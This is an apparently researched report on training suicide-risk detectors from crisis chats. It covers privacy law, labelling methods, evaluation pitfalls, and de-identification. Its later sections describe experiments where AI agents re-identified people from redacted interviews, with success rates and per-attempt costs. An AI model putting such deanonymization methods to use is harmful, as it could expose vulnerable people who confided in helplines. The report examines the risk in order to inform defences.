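Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for any use of personal data. One basis is consent. Another is "legitimate interests", which allows a use if the company's interests, or someone else's, are not outweighed by those of the person concerned. Article 9 also prohibits the use of health data, including data about mental health, unless a listed exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent but not legitimate interests.

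A message in which someone says they are suicidal is very likely health data under the GDPR. If so, a company needs more than legitimate interests to train on it, and a setting the person never changed is hardly explicit consent. Unlinking the message from the person's account doesn't take it outside the GDPR if the company can link it back.

According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic lists legitimate interests, and consent for feedback, among its grounds for training on users' chats, and it added scientific research in July 2026. The GDPR allows research on health data if EU or national law provides for it and suitable safeguards are in place. The regulation's preamble gives scientific research a broad meaning that includes privately funded work. It is debatable whether improving a commercial chatbot's crisis detector qualifies.

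Anthropic also added "vital interests" as a legal basis for purposes that include protecting people's safety. For health data, the GDPR allows this basis only when the person is unable to consent. It could justify an emergency call for someone who has lost consciousness, but it is a poor fit for training a classifier weeks later.

Europeans can also object to a use of their data that is based on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Anthropic promises to answer such requests within a month, or within three if they are complex, and warns that acting on requests about its training data is complicated. To object, a user would also need some reason to suspect that Anthropic had flagged her chat.

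HIPAA, the main American health-privacy law, covers healthcare providers, health insurers, the clearinghouses that process their transactions, and companies that handle data on their behalf. A patient's message to a provider such as Cerebral can come under HIPAA, but the same message typed into a personal ChatGPT or Claude account generally does not. Even a provider may reuse messages without the patient's permission once it has de-identified them to the law's standard.

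Some states have tried to fill this gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, requires companies to get consent for collecting health data beyond what they need to provide the service a person asked for. A chatbot company might argue that it needs a user's message to answer it, but it is harder to argue that providing the service requires training on the message.

Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* applies to residents of Washington and states with similar laws, and overrides the company's main privacy policy where the two conflict. It allows Anthropic to use health data to improve its services only "in an aggregated form", so training a safety classifier on individual conversations would seem to fall outside that permission. But the policy separately allows Anthropic to use health data to prevent violations of its Usage Policy, and the company might argue that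 a safety classifier does this.

It is also unclear whom the policy protects. Its text covers health information that users give Anthropic directly, which seems to include information typed into a chat. In its list of policy changes, however, Anthropic describes the policy as applying to people in these states who connect a health app to Claude. On that description, a user in Seattle who wrote that she was suicidal would not be covered unless she had also connected a health app, such as one for a fitness tracker. Anthropic's description does not determine what the state's law covers.

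### Minors

Anthropic requires Claude users to be at least 18 and asks them to confirm this when they sign up. According to Anthropic, its classifiers flag a conversation for review if the user mentions being younger, and the company disables the account if it confirms that the user is a minor. A sixteen-year-old who mentions her age while asking for help could therefore lose her account, and because her conversation was flagged, it might also fall under the training exception. Deleting such conversations after review would prevent Anthropic from training on the messages of a child whose account it had disabled.

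Stricter age checks require companies to collect more data. Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic may ask for an identity document or an image of the user's face. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists estimating a user's age as one reason the company processes personal data. A request for a passport may put off a teenager who turned to a chatbot because she wanted nobody to know about her crisis.

Teenagers can use ChatGPT, but their legal protection varies. Under the GDPR, an online service that relies on consent needs a parent to give or authorise it for children under 16, though countries may lower that age to 13. The US children's privacy law, COPPA, requires parental consent only for children under 13. A company can therefore train on an American fifteen-year-old's chats under its ordinary terms, while academics who asked her to take part in a study would generally have to ask her parents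 as well.

### Who may decide for the dead

Sophie Rottenberg, a public health policy analyst, was 29 when she died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist had not known how serious her situation was. Months later, the friend looked at Rottenberg's laptop and found that she had been confiding in ChatGPT. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared nearly 1,800 pages of the conversations with NPR. The family decided not to sue, and Reiley is pressing the AI industry to change.

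Conversations like these could be very useful for training a detector because they cover months and the outcome is known, whereas most labels record someone's estimate of the risk. But the person who wrote them can no longer give permission.

The law gives little guidance on who can consent to the use of a dead person's conversations. The GDPR does not apply to the dead, although EU countries may make their own rules. American research rules cover only living people. HIPAA protects medical records for 50 years after death, but it does not cover a private user's chats. In practice, the decision may fall to whoever can open the person's laptop, and to the company if it still has a copy of the chats.

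Rottenberg's parents have a strong claim to be heard. They knew her, they live with the loss, and they may be able to prevent the same thing from happening to another family. Her work in public health might suggest that she would have wanted to help too, though that is a guess. But she had told a chatbot what she had not told them, which makes their permission a weaker substitute for her own. Her silence doesn't show that she would have wanted the conversations kept private after her death, because people hide suicidal thoughts for many reasons, including to spare their families.

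Permission also depends on the use, so a family that shares a log with a journalist has not thereby agreed to its use in training. A journalist can leave out passages, and relatives can talk to her about what she plans to publish. Once a conversation is in a training set, engineers may copy it and reuse it for later models, and the family can't easily take it back. The text may also describe living friends and relatives who have never been asked.

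The best solution would be to ask people while they are alive, as organ donor registers do. OpenAI already invites adults to name a trusted contact in case of a crisis, and it could ask on the same screen what should happen to their conversations if they die. Most people would probably leave the question blank. Relatives should then be able to refuse on their behalf, and even if they agree, an ethics board should review the request before anyone trains on the conversations.

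## Turning transcripts into labelled training data

Once a service decides it may use a conversation, someone has to label it, and the detector learns to reproduce that label. If counsellors record "high risk" only when they have called an ambulance, a detector trained on their records learns to find conversations that led to an ambulance call. It will miss many people who want to die but have not said how or when.

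### Expressed thoughts, assessed risk and later attempts

In an invented example, a woman texts a helpline that her family would manage better without her. The counsellor asks whether she is thinking of suicide, and she says no. Earlier chats show that she attempted suicide last year, so the counsellor records high risk. She makes no attempt in the next six months. Someone labelling expressed suicidal thoughts might mark this chat "absent", someone labelling assessed risk would mark it "high", and someone labelling later attempts would mark it "none". None of these labels is a mistake, but a classifier trained on each kind would learn to detect something different.

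The right target depends on the intervention. If a chatbot shows a helpline banner, its classifier can detect expressed suicidal thoughts, because a person who says she wants to die should see the number whether or not she would ever act. If a helpline is ordering its queue, its classifier needs to predict assessed risk. That is harder to learn from text, since this counsellor's judgement was based on an attempt that the new chat never mentions.

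Few services find out about the suicide attempts they are trying to prevent. The Lebanese helpline in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* is anonymous and cannot link its records to national identifiers, so the researchers never learned what callers did afterwards.

Models predict suicide poorly in data where researchers can trace deaths. Researchers usually measure prediction with the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen other case. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy describes a 2017 study that tried to predict which American veterans would die by suicide within 26 weeks of an outpatient mental health visit. The AUC was 0.72 for veterans with an earlier psychiatric hospitalisation and 0.61 for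 the rest. Detectors of expressed suicidal thoughts or assessed risk often reach about 0.9, but their task is easier. Saltz and Leibowicz write that nobody can predict an attempt with any certainty, and that a person can move towards crisis and back within a single conversation.

### Who supplies the labels

Clinicians reading transcripts can pick up hints and weigh a whole conversation without having to answer it, but they cannot ask follow-up questions and know only what is in the text. Their time is also expensive. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated the same set of just 90 simulated conversations. With real conversations, every extra rater is also another stranger reading about someone's crisis.

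The labelling instructions matter as much as who does the labelling. At Cerebral, crisis specialists trained three people to label messages and settled the doubtful cases themselves. Swaminathan and colleagues counted ambiguous messages as crises, and included domestic violence and thoughts of killing someone else. Their detector was therefore trained to flag messages a specialist ought to see, a broader category than messages from suicidal patients.

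A standard scale makes judgements easier to compare. The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) has five items on suicidal thoughts, rising from a wish to be dead to a specific plan with intent. Researchers can apply it to old transcripts, but then they can score only what came up in the conversation. In Lebanon the operators asked the questions during the call, so nobody had to reread the transcripts to label them. Of the 438 calls with at least one item recorded, only 280 had all five. The researchers dropped a call if a missing answer could have changed its label, because treating "not recorded" as "no" might have taught the model to miss people. They also cite a Swedish review that found no such questionnaire accurate enough to use alone.

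Many helplines already have labels in the reports counsellors fill in after each chat, and using these costs less than having someone else read the transcripts. The reports can also reflect things the text leaves out, such as a person's earlier contacts. But counsellors fill them in while other people are waiting. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which staff had not assessed suicide risk in more than half of telephone crisis calls, so a "low risk" label may mean only that the counsellor did not ask about suicide.

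Developers can also use the therapist's reaction as a stand-in for a label. An alert at Talkspace, an American online therapy company, began this way. *Just in time crisis response*, by Bantilan, Malgaroli and colleagues, describes a first model built around the steps therapists take to prevent suicide. The model picked out patients who had probably expressed suicidal thoughts, and expert raters then read those patients' messages and graded the risk, from no risk to a suicide plan. With this method, the experts don't have to read the whole archive, and they can discard false positives. An alert could most help patients whose therapists noticed nothing, but the method misses them unless their messages resemble those of patients whose therapists reacted.

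The person seeking help can also supply a label. The Dutch helpline 113 asks people about hopelessness, feeling trapped and similar things before and after a chat. *The Most Effective Interventions for Classification Model Development to Predict Chat Outcomes* (Salmi, 2024) labelled a chat "improved" if the total score fell, and its best model predicted this label with 68% accuracy. Nobody has to read the chat to produce the label, but it records a change in distress, not danger, and it leaves out anyone who did not complete the second questionnaire.

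### Language models as labellers

An LLM judge, a large language model that labels conversations in place of a human reader, can process far more text than any clinician. For *Between Help and Harm* (2025), four experts and three language models labelled the same 206 messages. GPT-4o mini, the model that agreed best with the experts, then labelled all 2,046 messages in the study. The researchers had also checked some of the labels that came with their source data and found they were often wrong, so an LLM judge may well improve on the labels a developer would otherwise use.

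Developers check these judges with varying care. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) tested its crisis judge on 40 Reddit posts, while *DistressBench* (2026) compared a panel of three language models with three clinicians on 2,908 judgements. It measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The panel's kappa with the clinicians was 0.73, while the clinicians' kappa with one another was 0.64. This does not make the models better clinicians, because taking a majority of three reduces the effect of individual errors. The models were also grading chatbots' replies, and a model that recognises a good reply may still misjudge how much danger the user is in.

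Some developers keep only the examples on which several models agree. *CRADLE Bench* (2025) used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to label posts for training crisis detectors. At least two of them agreed on 4,181 posts, and all three on 3,058. About 10% of posts in the larger set had more than one label, for instance for two kinds of crisis, but only 6% did in the unanimous set. Requiring agreement gives cleaner labels but simpler posts, so the detector trains on fewer complicated ones. It also doesn't remove mistakes that all the models share, such as misreading a dialect.

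An LLM judge can perhaps label a conversation without any human reading it, but if the model runs on another company's servers, the text has to leave the service.

### What the trained detectors achieved

The most carefully labelled helpline dataset here comes from krisenchat, a German crisis text service for young people. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, Thomas (2025) used 1,348 chats with people aged 14 to 25 and treated acceptance of the service's terms as informed consent. Three raters practised on 50 other conversations, scored the chats separately on the C-SSRS, then discussed their differences until they agreed. Thomas reduced the scores to three classes: no suicidal thoughts, suicidal thoughts, and a more advanced stage involving a method, intent, preparation or an attempt.

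The model turns each message into numbers with a pretrained language model, and a second network reads the messages in order. Trained on 1,011 chats, it had an average AUC of 0.89 on the other 337. It correctly identified every chat without suicidal thoughts, but only 65% of those with suicidal thoughts and 72% of those at the advanced stage, mostly because it confused these two classes with each other. The selection of chats probably helped, because it removed some that a detector on the live service would have to score. Thomas left out chats that were very short or broke off early, and if a supposedly non-suicidal chat turned out to contain suicidal thoughts or severe self-harm, replaced it with a clearer one.

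The Utah study by Broadbent and colleagues shows how much you can miss by looking only at the AUC. They took 5,992 conversations from SafeUT, a text counselling app, and labelled them using the counsellors' own reports, combining moderate risk, high risk and emergency referrals as "higher risk". They compared a neural network with a simpler model based on word counts. The Lebanese researchers similarly compared two language models, one trained on the Arabic transcripts and the other on English translations.

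| Detector | AUC | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, neural network | 0.90 | 62% | 93% |
| Utah, word counts | 0.88 | 40% | 98% |
| Lebanon, English translation | 0.93 | 89% | 86% |
| Lebanon, Arabic | 0.91 | 67% | 93% |

In each pair the AUCs are almost the same, but one detector misses far more people. The AUC measures only how well a model ranks conversations, not where its threshold lies. It is also not the percentage of correct answers, though a company announcement published by HIT Consultant (2023) reported the AUC of 0.83 for Talkspace's final model as "83% accuracy". A useless detector can have high accuracy. Before training, the Arabic model in Lebanon found none of the high-risk calls and was still right 70% of the time, because 70% of the calls were not high-risk.

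Broadbent's team had four people reread the conversations on which the neural network and the counsellor disagreed, and more studies should do the same. The reviewers thought 47% of the 32 supposed misses were lower risk after all, and they agreed with the counsellor's "lower risk" label for only 40% of the 33 supposed false alarms. Some of the network's errors were therefore probably errors in the labels. But the team reread only the disagreements, so they couldn't measure how often the counsellor and the network were both wrong.

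SR-BERT, a detector for the Israeli helpline Sahar, had to find much rarer cases. Counsellors had labelled about 17,000 chats. About 18% showed general suicidal thoughts, and just under 1% (172 chats) showed a risk that the person would act within hours or days. When psychologists independently labelled 500 of the chats, they mostly agreed with the counsellors. SR-BERT encodes each message along with who sent it, then processes the conversation as a whole. Its developers also trained it to recognise risk factors from a list of 3,094 phrases that psychologists had compiled.

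The developers then split the work between two models. One separates chats with any suicide risk from the rest, and the other looks only at the risky chats to identify imminent danger. Imminent cases make up about 5% of the second model's training data, instead of 1%. This raised recall for imminent risk from 27% to 39%, so the system still missed most of these people. An expert who studied some of the errors found that the system tended to miss general suicidal thoughts when people talked around the subject for a long time, and imminent danger when they disconnected abruptly.

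In Lebanon the main difficulty was getting usable text without letting the recordings leave the helpline. A speech recognition model adapted to Levantine Arabic transcribed the calls on site, and a second program removed names of people, places and organisations. The researchers received only the redacted text, which can still contain a recognisable story. Only 383 of the 987 transcripts were usable, because many had no matching assessment or an incomplete one. Nobody measured how many words the software got wrong, although crying and overlapping voices make such calls hard to transcribe.

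In Lebanon, the test for detecting high-risk calls included only 18 of them. The English model found 16 and the Arabic model 12, but the study's margins of error are too wide to show which is better. The best models were better at picking out high-risk calls than calls with milder suicidal thoughts. The researchers think this is because people state a plan directly, while milder thoughts sound much like the general distress common in helpline calls.

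### Rare cases and inflated scores

Crises are rare in most archives, so labelling messages at random means reading many to find a few. Cerebral's team labelled 596 randomly chosen messages, all containing a phrase from its crisis list, and found 17 crises. At that rate they would have had to read about 13,000 messages to find the 382 crises they eventually used. Instead, they used a log of patients known to have had a crisis, and labelled messages those patients had written in the previous seven days. Of 606 such messages, 365 were crises.

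Selecting likely positives like this changes what the detector learns. Patients whose crises never reached the log are underrepresented, and the non-crisis messages are unusual because many come from people who were about to have a crisis. On a test set chosen the same way, the detector had an AUC of 0.82 and a specificity of 12%, meaning it correctly classified only 12% of non-crisis messages. In live use the AUC was 0.98 and the specificity 97%, largely because ordinary messages, such as those about appointments, are much easier to recognise as harmless. Swaminathan and colleagues also attribute the improvement to the larger share of non-crisis messages in live use. That share alone should not change the AUC, which measures how often a crisis message scores higher than a non-crisis one.

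Developers can also rebalance the labelled data. Undersampling discards common cases at random, oversampling copies rare ones, and reweighting makes a mistake on a rare case count for more during training. SMOTE creates artificial rare cases by blending the numerical versions of real ones. All of these methods raise the model's risk scores, because they make crises effectively more common in training than in real conversations.

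The size of the distortion is easiest to see in odds, the chance of a crisis divided by the chance of no crisis. If π is the real share of crises and π′ their share in the rebalanced data, then for a model that has otherwise learned correctly:

score odds = true odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

Suppose that 1% of conversations are crises and a developer rebalances the training data so that half are. The model's odds of a crisis will then be 99 times too high. A conversation with a true 5% chance of being a crisis has odds of 1 to 19, but the model's odds are 99 to 19, a score of 84%.

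This inflation matters little to a helpline that only sorts its queue, since the order stays roughly the same, but it matters to a service that uses a threshold. If the odds were inflated 99 times, the threshold of 1 in 21 that Cerebral calculated would flag messages with a true chance as low as about 1 in 2,000. Cerebral's scores were too high between 0.1 and 0.5, which the team accepted because inflated scores cause extra false alarms, not extra misses.

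Rebalancing often brings little benefit. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict which ovarian tumours were malignant, using data in which 20% were. With a threshold of 0.5 and no rebalancing, the models detected only about 30% of the cancers. Rebalancing raised this to around 70%, but so did lowering the threshold, and the AUC was about 0.8 with or without rebalancing. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on ten medical datasets with 605,842 patients. None of the three rebalancing methods they tested improved the AUC, and the predicted probabilities generally became less accurate.

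These studies used medical measurements, not conversations, and rebalancing did help SR-BERT. Its developers discarded some general-risk chats, copied imminent-risk ones and replaced phrases with others of similar meaning. This raised recall for imminent risk from 39% to 61%, while precision fell only from 43% to 40%. The evidence is weak, because the recall figures are consistent with 9 and 14 chats out of 23, and a lower threshold without rebalancing might have identified some of the same people.

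If a developer rebalanced the data at random, dividing the odds by the known factor should in principle restore the probabilities, but in practice it may not. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) cites simulations in which recalibration, adjusting scores to match observed frequencies, could not always correct the probabilities. The review also found that none of 71 studies of such methods had reported whether the probabilities were accurate. No single factor can correct for selection like Cerebral's, because it also changed what the non-crisis messages were like. The developer needs a sample of ordinary messages, labelled as they arrive.

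### The same person in training and testing

A classifier's test score should show how well it will work on people whose messages were not in its training data. In an invented example, a woman in crisis sends ten messages in a week, and most of them mention her dog, Biscuit. A developer splits all messages at random, which puts eight of hers in the training set and two in the test set. The classifier learns to associate "Biscuit" with a crisis and flags both test messages, but that association will not help it recognise anyone else in crisis.

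Suppose the test set has 100 crisis messages, 60 from people who also appear in the training set and 40 from people who do not. The detector finds 57 of the 60 and 24 of the 40. The developer reports a recall of 81%, but recall for new users is 60%.

The remedy is to put all of a person's messages in either the training set or the test set. Cerebral split its data by message, and some patients had written several, so the same patient could appear in both sets. If this raised the scores on the first test, the unusually hard non-crisis messages lowered them by more. The later test on a month of live messages is better evidence, although it could also have included patients from the training set.

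An anonymous helpline may be unable to tell which conversations came from the same person. The Lebanese researchers made sure that no call was in both the training and test sets, but someone who rang twice could have had a call in each. The test set had 18 high-risk calls, so each one accounts for more than five percentage points of recall, and one frequent caller could noticeably change the result.

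Test data can also influence a model through the choice of when to stop training. Thomas stopped when accuracy on the test set no longer improved, so the same 337 test chats were used to choose a version of the model and then to evaluate it. Thomas also oversampled the test set, which counts some chats more than once. Copying chats before the split would have been worse, because identical chats could have ended up in both the training and test sets. SR-BERT's developers were stricter and excluded their test chats even from the early training that used no labels.

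A service that cannot tell its users apart can still train a detector on one year's chats and test it on the next year's. Some people will appear in both years, but the detector will at least not be tested on the same week of the same crisis it was trained on.

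## Removing names and the risk of re-identification

A service usually de-identifies transcripts before giving them to labellers or engineers. This makes the writer harder to recognise, but someone may still be able to re-identify the transcript by linking it back to a named person. Under the GDPR, data is anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used. It matters whether de-identified crisis conversations meet that standard, especially because ethics boards often let researchers use de-identified text without consent.

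In an invented example, a 34-year-old nurse texts a helpline in a city of 500,000 people. She gives her name and phone number, mentions her street, and says her brother died in the spring.

### Finding and replacing direct identifiers

The first step is to find direct identifiers, which are details that can point to one person without other information, such as a name or phone number. Simple rules can find most phone numbers and email addresses because their format is predictable. Names are harder to find because some, such as Hope and Will, are also ordinary words. Developers therefore also use lists of known names, models trained to recognise names of people and places in text, and, increasingly, large language models.

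*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) compared ways of finding identifiers in 1,127 nursing notes, in which earlier researchers had replaced the real identifiers with fake ones. Rules found 26% of the identifiers, a model trained on clinical notes found 87%, and a language model running on a local computer found 96%. The two models together found 99%, because they missed different identifiers. But over 40% of what they marked was ordinary text, and a service that deletes all of it loses material a safety classifier could have used. When Burkin asked the language model to double-check its findings, it threw out about a quarter of the correct ones.

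The second step is to mask or replace what the program found. It can replace the nurse's name with a label such as [NAME] or with an invented name. If it uses invented names, a reader can't easily spot a real one that it missed. Invented names also suit a detector better, because the live messages it will score contain names rather than labels. Either way, the program should use the same replacement for a person throughout a conversation, or a brother who died may look like several people.

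Many projects only remove names and other direct identifiers. *Towards Understanding Counseling Conversations* (2024) used chats in which an American child abuse hotline had replaced names and street addresses, and it treats this as relieving ethical concerns. For *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026), researchers transcribed therapy sessions on their own machines and ran the text through Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that looks for items such as names, dates and email addresses. On phone services, a caller's voice can also identify them. *Speaker Anonymisation for Speech-based Suicide Risk Detection* (2025) tested ways of disguising adolescents' voices for use in risk detection. The Lebanese helpline avoided the problem by keeping its recordings on site and releasing only redacted text.

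### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model for finding identifiers. It is small enough to run on a laptop, so a helpline can use it without sending transcripts to another company. The model estimates whether each word fragment belongs to one of eight categories: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, private dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. A second procedure chooses the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, which makes the filter less likely to mask only half of a name. Users can set the filter to mask more text so that it misses fewer identifiers, or to mask less and miss more.

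OpenAI reports an F1 score of 96% on a large set of synthetic texts. F1 combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) in one number:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Here precision was 94% and recall 98%. After OpenAI corrected what it considered mistakes in the test's labels, F1 rose to 97%.

The filter did much worse on other kinds of text. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 54.5% on synthetic medical and legal questions. The score was low partly because that dataset uses a different definition from the filter's and counts only details about the person asking the question. When the team trained the filter further on a tenth of the dataset's training examples, F1 rose to 96%. A helpline could also train the filter on its own conversations, but someone would first have to mark the identifiers in a sample of them.

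Independent tests of the untrained filter also found large gaps. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, measured an average F1 of 0.78 for email addresses but only 0.40 for names. Burkin found that the filter caught 33% of the identifiers in one set of hospital notes and 29% in another, while Burkin's most thorough system caught 99% and 95%. The comparison favours Burkin's system because it was developed on similar notes. Hospital notes are also very different from text messages. Still, a helpline can't assume that a score of 96% on synthetic text will hold for its own archive.

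The evidence conflicts on how well the filter works in different languages. Uppala found scores close to zero for names in Persian and Ukrainian, but de Bourcy and colleagues report an F1 of 0.88 on synthetic Arabic texts and 0.90 on Russian ones. Uppala used names from general reference and news text. Many of these presumably belong to public figures, and OpenAI designed the filter to leave public information alone. That may explain some of the difference, though probably not all of it.

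The filter relies on nearby words, a weakness that matters more for chats. In tests by de Bourcy and colleagues, it found 92% of phone numbers when an explanation such as "my home number is" came just before the number, 57% when the explanation came after, and 32% when there was none. In a helpline conversation, the counsellor may ask for a number and the texter may reply with only the digits. If the helpline filters each message separately, the filter will often miss that number.

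OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter is not an anonymisation tool and recommends human review for medical text. The filter also tends, by design, to keep context that is not strongly tied to a person. If it worked perfectly on the nurse's conversation, it would remove her name, phone number and street but probably leave in her job, her age and her brother's death.

### Details that identify in combination

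None of those three details identifies the nurse alone. Suppose that 1 in 100 people in her city are nurses, 1 in 70 are her age, and 1 in 500 have recently lost a brother. If these details are independent of each other, the number of people expected to match all three is:

500,000 × 1/100 × 1/70 × 1/500 ≈ 0.14

Suppose a conversation with the names removed still shows that the user is a 34-year-old nurse who recently lost her brother, in a city with 5,000 nurses. About 71 of those nurses are 34, and the chance that any one of them recently lost a brother is small, about 1 in 500. Roughly 0.14 other nurses would therefore be expected to fit her description. The chance that nobody else fits it is about 87%, so anyone who finds a match has probably found her.

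Real details often aren't independent. Losing a husband is far more common at 75 than in the population as a whole, so the same calculation would underestimate how many people match a recent widow of that age. If 1 in 25 people her age had recently lost a spouse, instead of 1 in 500, about three people would match.

The calculation also shows how much protection the helpline gains by hiding each detail.

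| Change to the nurse's transcript | Others expected to match |
|---|---|
| None | 0.14 |
| Age given only as a ten-year range (1 in 7) | 1.4 |
| City removed, leaving a state of 6 million people | 1.7 |
| Brother's death removed | 71 |

Removing the mention of the death protects her far more than the other changes do, but the death is also the detail most worth keeping in a crisis detector's training data.

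Under the "Safe Harbor" method in HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, a provider removes a fixed list of identifiers, including names, phone numbers and places smaller than a state. Ages under 90 can stay, and the list does not mention jobs or bereavements. In a state of 6 million people, the nurse's transcript could meet this standard even if fewer than two other people there would be expected to match its details.

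*Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive Anonymization of Sensitive Text* (2026) uses a broader list of identifiers, which includes experiences, behaviour and hidden file data. The time of a message can also help identify someone. *Keyphrase Generative Representation of Youth Crisis Conversations Beyond Static Taxonomies* (2026), a study of the Canadian youth service Kids Help Phone, used 703,975 de-identified conversations that still had their timestamps and an approximate location. A parent who remembers seeing their child's light on at two in the morning on a particular date might need little more to identify the child's conversation.

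The risk also grows with the length of the record. *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences* (2026) describes diaries as especially vulnerable because they collect unusual details over time. The same applies to months of chats with one chatbot. Even with the mention of the death removed, one more detail shared by 1 in 50 people would cut the nurse's 71 possible matches to about 1.4.

A unique description is dangerous only if someone can find out who it describes. An obituary may name a man's surviving sister and a staff page may list her as a nurse, so someone could identify her even though no public register lists nurses whose brothers have died. Connecting the obituary to the staff page used to take a person time and some skill.

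### What the re-identification experiments found

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, picked out 24 interviews with scientists who mentioned published work, and had AI agents search the web for the publications. The agents found the right ones for six interviews. Some were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, while a joint paper only narrows the interviewee down to a few people. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

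Li told Anthropic, which replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A helpline could not say the same, because its texters never agreed to publication.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists from the same collection. Their agent seemed to identify nine correctly and two incorrectly, and gave no name for the other 22. In both experiments, the researchers judged the matches by hand because they had no list of the real participants.

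*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) avoided that problem by using invented interviews with people whose identities the researchers knew. They started with 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to public web pages. A language model used those pages to write an interview with each person, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. The five best of 15 AI systems then identified 47.0% to 48.3% of the subjects. Three models could identify 15% to 28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

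The systems' confidence was also a fairly good guide to their accuracy. When the six strongest systems expressed high confidence in a name, the name was correct 89% to 97% of the time. An attacker could therefore run such a system over a whole archive and ignore every uncertain answer.

Wen and Li next tested defences on 143 transcripts whose subjects at least one system had already named. Masking names with Presidio reduced the systems' average success from 75% to 62%. The best single system still succeeded on 85.3% of the transcripts, as many as all the systems combined. The researchers had already removed people's names, so Presidio found little to mask and changed fewer than one character in 200. The systems relied on ordinary phrases, such as a description of a job combined with a project and a period of time.

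*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, September 2026) considers an attacker who needs no web search. The hypothetical attacker is a chatbot company that stores users' earlier chats under their names and compares new anonymous chats with those. Among people using AI to write code, the company could correctly link at least one chat for 50% to 75% of known users. Among general users, the figure was at most about 10%. At the same setting, it wrongly matched up to 10% of people who had no earlier chats to match. Programs that rewrote the messages or disguised their style made little difference.

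This matters for companies that separate flagged conversations from the user's account before training on them, as Anthropic has described doing. The company still has the person's other chats and could in principle match the flagged conversations to them. Crisis conversations may be harder to link than coding sessions, in which programmers return to the same project day after day, because someone who usually asks for recipes may write about suicide only once.

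### How far this applies to crisis conversations

None of these experiments used crisis conversations, and an AI agent shouldn't be expected to name 48% of the people who text a helpline. Everyone in AgentDoxx had a public web page, and many were journalists, filmmakers or company founders. Even so, the best system's searches turned up the right name for only 53% of them. When the right name came up, the systems usually identified the person. They did best with professors, whose publications set them apart, and worst with actors, who share their credits with a whole cast. A sixteen-year-old with no public profile would be much harder to find this way.

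Wen and Li also searched for all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviewees. They counted a match as verified if the same name came up in at least three of four attempts, and 43 interviews (3.4%) met that standard. Nobody confirmed that those names were right. The 3.4% is a better guide to ordinary people than the 48%, but the interviewees were talking about their work, which tends to leave more traces online than a family quarrel does. If even a tenth of that rate applied to the Kids Help Phone conversations, about 2,400 of them would lead to a name.

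Crisis conversations contain fewer details about publications and more about deaths, separations and illness. Strangers may not know about these events, but the people closest to the writer do. The nurse's mother only has to read one transcript and consider whether it is about her daughter, rather than search a city of 500,000. A controlling partner could do the same, and might punish the nurse for what she wrote. The nurse's employer may have her age and the dates of her bereavement leave on file.

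The closest evidence on re-identification comes from *Anonpsy* (Lim and Kim, 2026). Lim and Kim gave five psychiatrists case histories from a textbook, followed by two rewritten versions of each, and asked how easily someone who knew the patient could recognise the case. On a scale from 1 to 5, a score of 3 meant that such a person might plausibly link it to the patient. Versions rewritten by a language model told to change places, relationships and distinctive events still averaged 2.8. Lim and Kim's own method, which changes the circumstances of each event more systematically, averaged 1.5. The psychiatrists had just read the original story, so they were in something like a relative's position, but a real relative would also know things that the text leaves out.

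Relatives and employers rarely have access to the archive, though they might see a transcript if it leaked, if a researcher quoted it, or if one of them worked on the project. AI agents mainly help a stranger who has stolen the archive, since he has the text but doesn't know the people.

Wrong matches can also do harm. Two of the 11 names that Lermen and colleagues obtained seemed to be wrong. If an agent made the same mistake with a crisis transcript, someone who had never contacted a helpline could be taken for suicidal, and would find it hard to prove otherwise.

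### What each defence costs a detector

In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) compared defences on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that AI agents had apparently identified. They ran three attackers against each version and measured how much information about the interviewees and their views survived.

| Defence | Still identified, of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
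| Masking names with Presidio | 26–40 | 96% |
| Rewriting with a short instruction | 11–18 | 87% |
| Rewriting adapted to each person | 0–7 | 69–76% |
| Replacing words at random, strongest setting | 0 | 0% |

In the adapted rewriting, an agent first works out which details could identify this particular person. A language model then masks the risky passages and writes several replacements. Further checks are used to pick a version that reveals little about the person while keeping as much of the content as possible.

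The percentages measure information about people's working lives, so they don't show how well a crisis detector would do. When Li and colleagues used a fixed list of eight attributes, such as age, job and relationship status, the rewritten text kept 95% of the facts about what people did and thought, but only 75% of the facts about who they were. In a crisis conversation, the same rewriting would probably keep expressions of hopelessness, but it might remove the fact that someone lives alone or has just lost a brother, because such facts help to identify a person as well as to assess the risk.

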